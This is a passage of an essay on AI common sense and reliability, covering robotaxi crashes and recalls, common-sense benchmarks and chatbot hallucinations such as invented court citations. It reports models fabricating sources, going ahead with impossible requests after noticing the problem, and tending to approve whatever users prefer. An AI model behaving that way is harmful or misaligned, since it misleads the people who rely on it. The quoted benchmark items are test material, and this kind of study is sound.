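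The car was already in that lane, but somebody had mislabelled the lane's edge in the car's stored map, so the software did not accept the place as a stopping point. Less than two seconds after the impact the car moved off again, reached 7.7 mph and dragged the woman about 20 feet. One camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The car stopped only because one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Exponent observed that an alert driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without looking.

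Pulling out of traffic is a sensible rule after a minor scrape. It depends on an unstated condition, that nobody is under the car.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with news reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision. They decided to play a video to the regulators and "let the video speak for itself", and nobody pointed out the dragging. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Journalists saw a version that ended before the car hit the woman.

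The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) found that two of the written reports Cruise had to file left out the dragging. According to NHTSA's settlement with the company, Cruise had sent the agency the full video before it filed the first of them. Quinn Emanuel, which was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators, used this to argue that Cruise had not meant to deceive anyone. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

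California suspended Cruise's permit three weeks after the crash. Cruise then stopped driverless service everywhere and recalled all 950 of its cars, and NHTSA fined it $1.5 million, according to Newsday. Cruise's chief executive and other senior managers left. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business. Cruise might have survived the software fault, which it fixed within weeks, if it had told officials about the dragging at once.

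### Waymo's record

Waymo has had far more driving to learn from than Uber or Cruise. Waymo (2026) analysed more than 220 million miles that its cars had driven without a human driver up to the end of March 2026, in five areas. It compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance,

expected crashes = Σ mᵢ × bᵢ,

where mᵢ is Waymo's mileage in city i and bᵢ is the rate at which people crash there. The reduction is one minus the ratio of Waymo's crashes to the expected number. A crash counts whoever was at fault. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, gives the differences as numbers of crashes, from which one can work out roughly how many there were:

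| Type of crash | Reduction | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 94% | about 48 | about 3 |
| Airbag deployed | 82% | about 370 | about 70 |
| Any reported injury | 82% | about 860 | about 155 |

The results have held up as the mileage has grown. The reduction in serious-injury crashes was 91% by mid-2025 and 92% in Waymo's previous update. In an earlier paper covering 56.7 million miles, accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

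Waymo did this analysis itself, which is a reason for caution, but parts of it can be checked. Companies must report crashes of automated cars to NHTSA, so Waymo cannot easily leave out a serious one. Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review and includes work with the reinsurance firm Swiss Re. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025), Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who spent weeks going through the data, arrived at the same 91%. But he used Waymo's published data, so he tested its calculations more than the accuracy of the data.

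The human crash data is usually the weakest part of such a comparison. People do not tell the police about every minor crash, which can make human drivers look safer than they are, while a robotaxi company has to report nearly everything. Underreporting matters least for crashes with serious injuries or deployed airbags, which are hard to hide. Differences in where people drive could make human drivers look much worse than they are. Waymo claims only that the people in its comparison drove in the same areas over the same period, not that they were "traveling identical routes", as Quartz puts it. Waymo's data hub uses human crash rates for surface streets, so it does not measure how the cars do on freeways. In 2025 Waymo left Atlanta and Mountain View, California, out of the calculation because it had too few miles there.

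Quartz also reports analysts' warnings that the cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped, and that the very worst crashes are rare. That rarity limits what anyone can conclude about deaths. Drivers in the United States kill somewhat more than one person per 100 million miles, so average drivers would be expected to cause only two or three deaths over Waymo's whole distance. Even the 94% reduction is based on about three crashes. That count is consistent with a true long-run average from under one to about nine, so the real reduction could be anywhere between 80% and 99%. Even 80% would be a large improvement, and the results for all injuries, based on many more crashes, also show a reduction.

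The human benchmark includes drunk, exhausted and texting drivers, so it is the right one for estimating how many injuries a city avoids when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic. A sober, careful driver deciding whether to take a Waymo would want to know how it compares with other sober, careful drivers. Its safety advantage over them is presumably smaller, but nobody seems to have measured it well.

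### Buses, blackouts and hand signals

Waymo's cars also fail in ways that hardly any licensed driver would, and these failures barely show up in injury statistics. In the United States, drivers must stop and wait for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped for the bus and then drove past it. The school district in Austin recorded 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta recorded another six. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly, then set off while a student was crossing, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report from November 2026.

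In November 2025 Waymo finished updating the software that controls how its cars behave around school buses, and in December it issued a recall covering more than 3,000 cars. NHTSA is now asking whether the repair worked, because most of the incidents it is reviewing happened afterwards. Waymo says it has made further improvements and has had no citations since March 2026. The company may have needed several attempts to get the repair right. If so, children were crossing in front of cars with a known fault for some months.

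On 20 December 2025 a power failure put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at the dark signals and blocked streets. Waymo suspended its service that evening. The company said its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, as the law requires, but sometimes requests confirmation from a remote employee. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that the answers came too slowly. People who meet one dark signal after another soon work out that the power is off and stop wondering about each. The software's lack of common sense caused a traffic jam, a much less serious failure than driving through the junctions without checking.

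Waymo recalled thousands of cars earlier in 2026 after some had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The problem continued, and in November California barred the company's cars from its freeways. Waymo then took them off freeways nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, another Reuters report, says that Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes but was still working on a remedy.

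*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) also covers a second recall, issued because the cars were failing to stay stopped when police officers directed traffic by hand. In one case, a car had followed an officer's directions, then something briefly blocked the officer from view and a collision occurred. The two recalls covered all 4,488 driverless vehicles in the fleet. The instruction to stop seems to have lapsed when the officer went out of sight. People assume that an order stands until someone withdraws it. McCarthy and Hayes found this kind of default about what stays the same very hard to write down. NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California.

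### Driving within limits

A car can therefore lack common sense about buses and police officers and still injure far fewer people than human drivers do. This is probably partly because most crashes don't come from a failure to understand something. People look away, drive too fast, fall asleep or drink. Software does none of these, and with sensors watching every side of the car all the time, it can avoid many collisions without common sense.

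The rest comes from arranging the task so that the software meets fewer situations that call for judgement. A detailed map shows where the lanes, signals and crosswalks are, so the software can focus on detecting what has changed. The company avoids many unusual cases by choosing the streets and weather in which the cars drive. Backup systems can catch errors in the main one. When the software cannot resolve a situation, it can stop and request help from a person, who supplies the everyday knowledge it lacks.

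None of these measures is enough to make a car safe. Uber's car in Tempe had a precise map and a fixed route that the fleet had driven tens of thousands of times, but Uber had switched off one backup and cut the number of people watching from two to one. Cruise had maps, a limited area and a remote assistance centre, but a map error helped to cause the dragging. Remote help works only when staff can keep up with the cars' requests, as the power cut showed. The software must also detect that it needs help, which the Cruise car and the Waymo cars that drove past school buses failed to do.

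Because Waymo uses all these measures together, the evidence cannot show how much each contributes to its results. The evidence applies to Waymo's cars on the surface streets where the company has tested them, and is of little use for judging a rival with less testing or the same cars elsewhere. Limiting where the cars drive also helps after a failure. When Waymo's cars kept driving into closed freeway lanes, the company could take them off freeways within days and continue carrying passengers on city streets.

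## 2011 to 2026: Tests of common sense and what passing them showed

Since 2011, researchers have written several tests of whether a machine has common sense, using tasks meant to be impossible without it. Programs have passed some of these tests, but people still dispute how much passing shows about a program's common sense.

### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2011 Hector Levesque, later the co-author of *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, proposed a replacement for the Turing test. A program passes the Turing test if people who exchange typed messages with it take it for a person, and Levesque objected that a program could do well by joking and changing the subject. His test consists of questions with a correct answer that nearly any adult can give at once.

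One question in the Winograd Schema Challenge uses the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" and asks what is too big. If "small" replaces "big", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a reader has to know that a thing must be smaller than a suitcase to go inside it. Levesque named the test after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who had used a similar pair of sentences in the early 1970s.

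Levesque published the full rules in 2012 with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. Changing one word in a question had to reverse its answer, so a program that always picked the first noun would get only half the questions right. They also ruled out questions that a program could answer just by knowing which words tend to occur together. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" breaks this rule because pills can't be pregnant.

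Programs did badly at first. A contest in New York in July 2016 offered a $25,000 prize for a program that did about as well as people. The first round had 60 pronoun questions, and entrants needed 90% to advance. Random guessing would have scored about 45%, because some questions had more than two possible answers. The best program scored 58%, and the organisers never held the second round, which would have used Winograd-style sentence pairs.

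Language models soon did much better. In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google replaced the pronoun with each of the two nouns in turn and had a model compare the results. Their program chose the trophy if

p(... because the trophy is too big) > p(... because the suitcase is too big),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the wording. This method got almost 64% of the standard set of 273 questions right. GPT-2, a model from OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, reached about 71% in early 2019. Later that year Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI trained a model on about 40,000 similar questions, which they had paid people to write, and it scored 90%. People score between 92% and 97%.

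Few researchers took this as proof of common sense, partly because some of the questions broke the 2012 rule. One describes a tree that crashes through the roof of a house and asks what the owner must get repaired. People repair roofs, not trees, so word association alone gives the answer. Paul Trichelair and colleagues classed 37 of the 273 questions as answerable by word association, and the models they tested did much better on those than on the rest.

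Yanai Elazar and colleagues objected to the scoring in 2021. They gave credit only when a program got both sentences of a pair right, so random guessing scored 25% and always choosing the same noun scored nothing. By this measure, several well-known models did no better than chance unless they had first trained on thousands of similar questions. The group concluded that most of the progress came from that training. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Davis and Morgenstern, with Gary Marcus and two others, accepted that programs had beaten the test. They thought it was a weaker test than they had expected, since a system could pass it and still lack common sense.

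The critics had ruled out word association years before any program passed their test, which makes it harder to suspect them of disowning the test only because a machine had passed. The complaint about special training has held up less well, because in 2023 GPT-4 answered 87.5% of Sakaguchi's questions correctly after seeing only five examples, compared with 94% for people. But such questions had been on the web for years by then, and GPT-4's training data may have included some of them. According to *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025), a survey of reasoning tests, when models reach human scores on a test, it is generally unclear whether they have become more capable or have seen the questions before.

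### SimpleBench

SimpleBench, a test from 2024, reduces that risk by keeping most of its questions private. Its author, known publicly as Philip, runs the YouTube channel AI Explained. The questions concern space and time, social situations and misleading wording, according to SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*. In one published sample, a woman drops ice cubes into a pan where an egg is frying, and the test-taker must say how many whole cubes are in the pan after three minutes. The question includes numbers for calculating an average, but the answer is none because the ice melts.

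Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, explains in *SimpleBench* that the test has 213 questions with six options each, and that a model's score is its average over five attempts. Random guessing would score about 17%. The table gives some of the scores since 2024.

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August version) | 2024 | 17.8% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 41.7% |
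| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March version) | 2025 | 51.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version) | 2025 | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | early 2026 | 79.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 81.9% |

The human baseline is 83.7%, from nine people, and it is unclear whether a machine has beaten it. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by a web browser company, gives a leaderboard from 8 September 2026 on which Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.6%, GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5% and the standard GPT-6 Astra 83.6%. Tabbit marks these figures as unverified. In November 2026 the introduction on SimpleBench's own site still listed Claude Fable as the top model, at 81.9%, below the human baseline. The introduction may be out of date, but it doesn't confirm Tabbit's figure.

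The answer matters less than it seems, because the baseline is so imprecise. Each of the nine people answered 25 questions, which makes 225 answers. Even if every answer were an independent sample, the standard error would be

√(0.837 × 0.163 / 225) ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points, so the true average for people like these could easily lie anywhere from 79% to 89%. With only nine people the real uncertainty is larger. The 2.9 points between Fable 5.1 and the baseline are well within it, and so are the 1.8 points by which Fable 5 fell short. An earlier version of the site claimed that English-speaking people could score over 90%. All this evidence supports is that the best models now do about as well as an ordinary person on the test.

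SimpleBench also gives models help they would not get in everyday life. Its standard prompt includes instructions to pick the most realistic answer and to think step by step, and the correct answer is always among the six options. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model would apply everyday knowledge unprompted, which is part of common sense.

### 10,000 people at the car wash

The car-wash question gives no such help. It asks only whether to walk or drive, and most of the models that Wunderlich tested got it wrong. In his survey of 10,000 people, only 71.5% chose "drive", which contradicts his article's opening claim that any human instinctively knows the answer. He admits that he had expected a far higher figure.

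About 2,850 people therefore chose "walk", though they surely know that a car has to be at the car wash. One possible explanation is carelessness. But if everyone who read the question properly chose "drive" and everyone else chose at random, half of the random answers would be right, so 57% of the 10,000 would have to have been guessing. That seems too many, even for people with little reason to care. Some people probably did read the question and were misled by the short distance, as the models were.

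Anyone who stops to think would know the answer, but many people answering quickly would get it wrong. This weakens the claim that the models failed in a way no person would. The failures still matter, because a company that uses a model for advice usually wants answers as good as those of someone who has stopped to think, as the trained raters in the study by Li and colleagues did.

Wunderlich adds that GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten, answered about as reliably as the average person. The two success rates measure different things. The 71.5% comes from 10,000 people who each answered once, and a person who chose "drive" would probably choose it again the next day. GPT-5's 70% comes from one model that gave different answers to the same question. An organisation can find out which of its employees are careful and give them the delicate work, but it can't tell in advance which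 of GPT-5's answers will be wrong.

### Right once and right every time

A single question can also mislead, because a model may fail it for some peculiar reason or pass it because the question has become famous. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) therefore has 100 questions, five in each of 20 categories. One asks whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 metres along the shore to have a boat repaired. Others ask about using a broken device to fix itself, or about watching something from a place where nobody could see it.

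Tang reports accuracy, the share of all answers that were right, and consistency, the share of questions that a model got right on every attempt. Eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the test:

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking | 80.3% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58% |
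| GPT-5.4 with extended thinking | 74.0% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 27% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 39.7% | 24% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 with extended thinking have almost the same accuracy, but Haiku is less consistent. Tang writes that each model answered every question ten times, but the published totals are 300 answers per model, which fits three attempts at each of 100 questions. If there were three attempts, Haiku gave 223 right answers, and 174 of them came from the 58 questions it always got right. The other 49 must come from at least 25 questions, since Haiku got each of these right at most twice. So Haiku was sometimes right and sometimes wrong on at least a quarter of the test. The same calculation gives at least 10 such questions for Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking. Ten attempts would probably have lowered every consistency score, because one wrong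 answer is enough to fail a question.

Extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, raised accuracy by only about 3 points for both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. It helped considerably with questions about what a speaker intends, but the models did worse with it in some other categories, as GPT-5.4 did on simple physics. Each category had five questions, so the differences within categories could easily be due to chance.

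BrainBench's main weakness is that nobody tested its questions on people. Tang says an average adult should answer each one correctly within seconds, but Wunderlich had the same expectation of adults until he asked 10,000 of them. Some of the questions look debatable. One asks whether someone whose internet connection is down should search online for help or call the provider. The official answer is to call, but anyone with a mobile phone could reasonably search. Three of the 100 questions were never answered correctly by any model, and without a human baseline it's hard to say whether the models or the questions were at fault.

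### How distance and goal move the answer

A right-or-wrong score hides how close a model came to the other answer. Li and colleagues, in their study of the car-wash question, used seven openly available models, whose internal probabilities anyone can read. For each version of the question they computed

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive),

where p(walk) and p(drive) are the probabilities that the model gives to the two words as its final answer. A score of zero means that the model is evenly split, a positive score favours walking and a negative one favours driving. With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models had average scores between 2.2 and 13.8. The lower figure means odds of about nine to one in favour of walking, and the higher one about a million to one.

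The team then varied the distance, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance should decide. If a model properly applied the fact that the car must be at the car wash, its car-wash score would stay below zero at every distance. Instead the two curves had nearly the same shape:

s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee shop, d) + δ,

where d is the distance and δ is a roughly constant shift between −2.0 and −10.1, depending on the model. If the preference for walking was strong enough, it outweighed the need to bring the car.

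This also explains the one success, by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, which favoured driving in every wording of the car-wash question. Its curve fell with distance like the others, but it barely preferred walking even for coffee 10 metres away, where its score was 0.9. A shift of about −2.5 was therefore enough to take it below zero, in favour of driving. The same model chose "drive" only once in Wunderlich's ten tries, though he worded the question differently and asked for a reason. It also came last of fourteen models on a separate set of 142 everyday questions with unstated conditions, with 70.6% right, so a buyer who relied on Li's car-wash result alone would have picked the weakest model on that set.

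Li and colleagues also hid or replaced parts of the question. Removing the distance moved every model towards driving. Changing the goal, which makes driving necessary, had smaller effects, and their direction varied between models. The size of these effects depended a lot on the replacement words, so the team relies more on the distance curves.

The curves come from models that had to answer without reasoning first, but reasoning apparently doesn't remove the problem. On the study's paired scenarios, ten models running with their normal reasoning settings chose the right action in 73% of cases where an object had to be at the destination. For other kinds of condition, such as a service that a shop doesn't offer, they did so in 92% to 100% of cases.

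### Impossible errands

The 1,145 impossible requests in SaliTrap, the test by Wu and colleagues, fall into four groups. Some lack the right tool, like the slotted spoon for carrying water. Some put a tool where it can't work, such as a lighter 50 metres under water. Others reverse time, such as buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. The rest offer a lookalike where only the real thing will do, such as a photograph of banknotes as payment.

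The team started from examples that experts wrote and had a language model produce variations. Another strong model then tried each request. If it spotted the problem and refused, the team's software rewrote the request to hide the problem better. The software kept the versions that caused a failure and still sounded natural. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but because it selects for failures, the low scores don't represent everyday use.

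The results are more useful for separating two skills, noticing a problem and acting on it. The study reports that GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, complied 86% of the time after it recognised the problem. This figure leaves out the answers in which it objected straight away, so it makes the model look worse than it was. Counting every answer that raised the problem at some point gives a fairer comparison:

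| Model | Raised the problem | Raised it and refused | Raised it and did the task anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68% | 55% | 14% |
| GLM-5.1 | 71% | 27% | 44% |

GLM-5.1 noticed the problem slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.7 but was far less likely to change its answer as a result. Each model therefore probably has the relevant knowledge in about 70% of cases, and GLM-5.1 scored lower almost entirely because it more often failed to act on what it noticed. Requests with more numbers caused more failures in every category, which fits the finding that the short distance misleads models about the car wash.

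### Instructions that help, and where they stop helping

If models have the knowledge, a reminder might be enough to make them use it. Wu and colleagues put a short instruction before every request to two models, and every version of the instruction raised scores substantially. The most effective version told the model to check first whether the task was physically possible.

But every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by testing reminders on their paired scenarios. They tried three kinds of instruction on four models and measured whether each model got better at telling cases where a condition applied from cases where it didn't. Only one of the twelve combinations helped, raising DeepSeek R1's score by just 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions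 made it apply more conditions that weren't there.

A different instruction told the model to imagine that the most obvious resource was missing. DeepSeek R1's score then fell from 0.84 to about 0.53, because it behaved as though a condition always applied. Its score on cases with a real condition hardly changed, so a test made only of those cases would not have revealed the problem.

Researchers often use a language model to grade answers, and it can go wrong in the same way. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a marking guide that named the hidden condition, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in the cases where the condition didn't apply. With a guide that contained only the question and the correct answer, its marks were right every time.

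A method that works in a test can also fail once someone builds it into a product. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, examined STAR, an instruction that tells a model to work through the situation, task, action and result. In an earlier study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered the car-wash question correctly without help, but did so in 17 of 20 attempts with STAR. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered correctly in all 100 attempts when STAR was the main part of a ten-line prompt.

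Jo then tried the same STAR instruction inside the prompt of InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews. That prompt had grown to more than 60 lines as developers added rules about style, length and the exact use of numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in 0 of 20 attempts with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

Jo thinks the order of the answer caused the error. InterviewMate's prompt told the model to lead with specifics, which encourages it to give a conclusion before working through the steps. In a separate trial, the answer first recommended walking, then stated that the car had to be there, and finally recommended driving. By then, a user in an interview might already have repeated the opening line.

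The explanation is plausible, since a language model produces its words in order and can't revise the ones it has already printed. But Jo never removed the answer-first instruction to see whether the score recovered, and didn't test prompts between 10 and 60 lines. The study covers only one question and one company's models. It does show that a perfect score on a short prompt doesn't guarantee one on a long prompt. That is a problem for buyers, because products almost always use long prompts.

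### Jagged capability

Some of these results are more surprising because models from the same companies do better than nearly everyone at some very difficult tasks. Researchers call this pattern jagged capability, meaning skill that is superhuman on some tasks and poor on others that people find as easy or easier.

FrontierMath is a set of problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, with answers that a computer can check. Its hardest level, Tier 4, has research-level problems that can take a specialist days or weeks. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, solved 98% of them. Vellum, a software company, reports 97.6% for Astra and 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems, which is a reason for some caution, but a model could hardly score this high without having learned a great deal of mathematics.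 Astra's results on expert tests are uneven. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of specialist questions, it scored 57.2% with tools, while Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, tests something closer to everyday learning. The model plays simple abstract games on a grid without being told the rules or the aim. It has to experiment to work out what each action does and what counts as winning, and then plan. People can solve all of the games. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. Six months later Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

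The lower score comes from ARC Prize's standard setup, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes down. The higher one comes from a setup that uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long sessions. ARC Prize treats the standard setup as the fair comparison between companies. The 37-point difference is further evidence that a score depends on the setup as well as the model, as it did in Jo's study.

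With OpenAI's features, Astra used fewer moves than people on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves among those who finished each level. This makes the comparison fairly demanding for Astra, because it excludes anyone who gave up. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in the number of moves and acknowledges that they have lost it. It doesn't claim that Astra has general human ability, and adds that its games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals.

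Part of the jaggedness may come from differences in what the tests state and whether they give feedback. A FrontierMath problem states every condition that matters. An ARC-AGI-3 game states none, but it responds to every move, so a player who has guessed wrong soon finds out. The car-wash question doesn't state that the car has to be at the car wash, and it gives no feedback, so the mistake would show only when the customer arrived on foot. This explanation is a guess, and nobody seems to have tested it directly.

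Physical tasks give the clearest contrast. Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In May 2026 Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave several models the instruction manual, and asked them in which step each part first appears. The best models were right about 40% of the time, while people could apparently finish the job in well under half an hour, as Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) reports.

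In text the jaggedness has become much less extreme. If Tabbit's figures are right, Astra matches the average of nine people on SimpleBench while solving mathematics that few people could attempt. Its abilities are still uneven, but it no longer does poorly on the easy questions. The car-wash studies are older than Astra and Fable 5.1. Wu and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and Li and colleagues tested models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which came out in February and March 2026, as they stood in July. The studies therefore don't show whether the September models fail the same questions, and a high score on a multiple-choice test hasn't predicted success on these questions before.

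Epoch AI's article argues that such failures matter less than they appear to. Its writer says they are getting harder to find and compares them to the slips people make when they don't think carefully. GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got one of his favourite school-level problems wrong, but people get it wrong too. He also suspects that in a larger piece of work a model would usually catch its own mistake, though perhaps not at the first attempt.

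The SimpleBench scores fit the claim that failures are harder to find, but the claim about catching mistakes is doubtful. GLM-5.1 noticed the impossible part of many requests and did the task anyway, and the model in Jo's trial corrected itself only after giving the wrong advice. Someone reading a model's text may still reach the correction, but if the model can also act, for instance by sending a message or changing a file over a long task, the correction can come too late.

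## 2022 to 2026: Chatbots in courts, customer service, news and medicine

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many of the chatbot errors that caused trouble were harder to catch than the car-wash mistake. They were about court decisions, refund rules, news reports and medical symptoms, and most people can't tell whether an answer about these is true without looking it up.

### Why language models invent facts

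Researchers call a plausible false statement from a language model a hallucination. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Three popular chatbots also each gave a different wrong title for his dissertation.

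The group, most of whom work at OpenAI, traces these errors to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, developers fit the model to a huge body of text. Even if every sentence in that text were true, the model would still have to give some probability to sentences it had never seen, and it can avoid the false ones only if it can tell them from the true ones. The group proves that

err ≥ 2 × err_c − V/E − δ.

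Here err is the share of the model's output that is false. err_c is the share of statements that would be misclassified if the model's probabilities were used to sort an equal mixture of true and false statements. V is the number of plausible statements that are true, and E is the number that are false. δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies, and pretraining tends to make this mismatch small.

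A model can easily tell correct spellings from incorrect ones because spelling follows patterns, so the formula's minimum error rate for spelling is near zero. Birthdays are harder because they follow no pattern, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, which makes V/E tiny. A model that can't tell right birthdays from wrong ones misclassifies up to half of the mixture, which pushes the minimum error rate towards 100%. The model can learn a famous person's birthday because the training text repeats it. But if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the group expects the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

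This result covers models straight after pretraining. It doesn't make hallucination inevitable, because a program that always answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. In the second stage, developers adapt the model for use and could teach it to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues think that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, which is always better than nothing. If a wrong answer cost k points, a guess would earn

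p − k(1 − p),

which is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of three points, a model would gain by answering only if it was more than 75% likely to be right. The group wants the main benchmarks to stop penalising uncertainty, and expects little from adding more specialised hallucination tests.

The argument about incentives is convincing, but it is not experimental evidence, and nobody knows how much changing the scoring would reduce hallucination. It also suits OpenAI, because it spreads the blame across the whole field. Knowing a stranger's birthday doesn't take common sense, but nearly any adult would realise that they didn't know it, and the models' answers showed no sign of that.

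### Search, newer models and a rising number of fake references

Developers have since connected most chatbots to search engines, so that answers can draw on documents instead of on what the model retained from training. Extended thinking also gives many models a chance to correct a draft. Newer models seem much less likely to invent sources. UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* summarises an analysis that *Nature* reported in November 2026. The researchers tested 20 models released from mid-2024 to late 2026, using the original prompts for 50 widely cited quirks of language models described between late 2022 and late 2025. The newest models almost never attributed information to academic sources that didn't exist. Nearly half of the quirks had mostly disappeared, on average about 16 months after they were first described. Three had become stronger, including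 a tendency to approve of whatever the user prefers.

The researchers published this as a blog post without peer review, and the famous prompts may have been in the newer models' training data, as with the Winograd questions.

AI tools that look up sources before answering can still misrepresent them. Varun Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools of this kind and reported hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in a 2025 article, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Their count included answers that cited a real source for a claim it didn't support. The tools ran on older models, so the rates may be lower now.

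Fake references in published research have multiplied. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 references to works that don't exist. A Columbia University team found invented references in one of every 277 papers that the medical database PubMed indexed in the first seven weeks of 2026, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing*. Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia, thinks the wider use of language models, including older ones, probably explains the rise. Authors had also mostly used 2025 models to write the papers that appeared in early 2026. Errors can keep increasing while the best models improve, because so many more people are using language models.

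### Invented cases in court

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued the airline Avianca in New York for a personal injury. When the airline asked the judge to dismiss the case, the passenger's lawyers, whose research subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions, used ChatGPT to find precedents. They filed a brief citing at least six decisions that no court had made. When the airline's lawyers and the judge asked about the cases, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they presented as copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written those too, according to the summary of the ruling in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*.

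In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found bad faith, mainly because of what they did after the problem came up. Common sense would not have helped ChatGPT here, because whether a court decision exists is not a matter of everyday knowledge. ChatGPT supplied false information, and two lawyers with a duty to read the cases relied on it. Psychologists had studied the reasons for this kind of reliance since the 1980s.

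Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started a database in April 2025 to find out whether AI hallucinations were really a problem for courts. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. On 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Lee (2026), a barrister, keeps a separate list for the United Kingdom in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*.

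Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the unfinished fourth. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. Some of it is probably due to delays in finding decisions. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November but listed only 117 for the fourth quarter, so some of the additions seem to be older. Despite the decline, about 60% of all the cases date from 2026.

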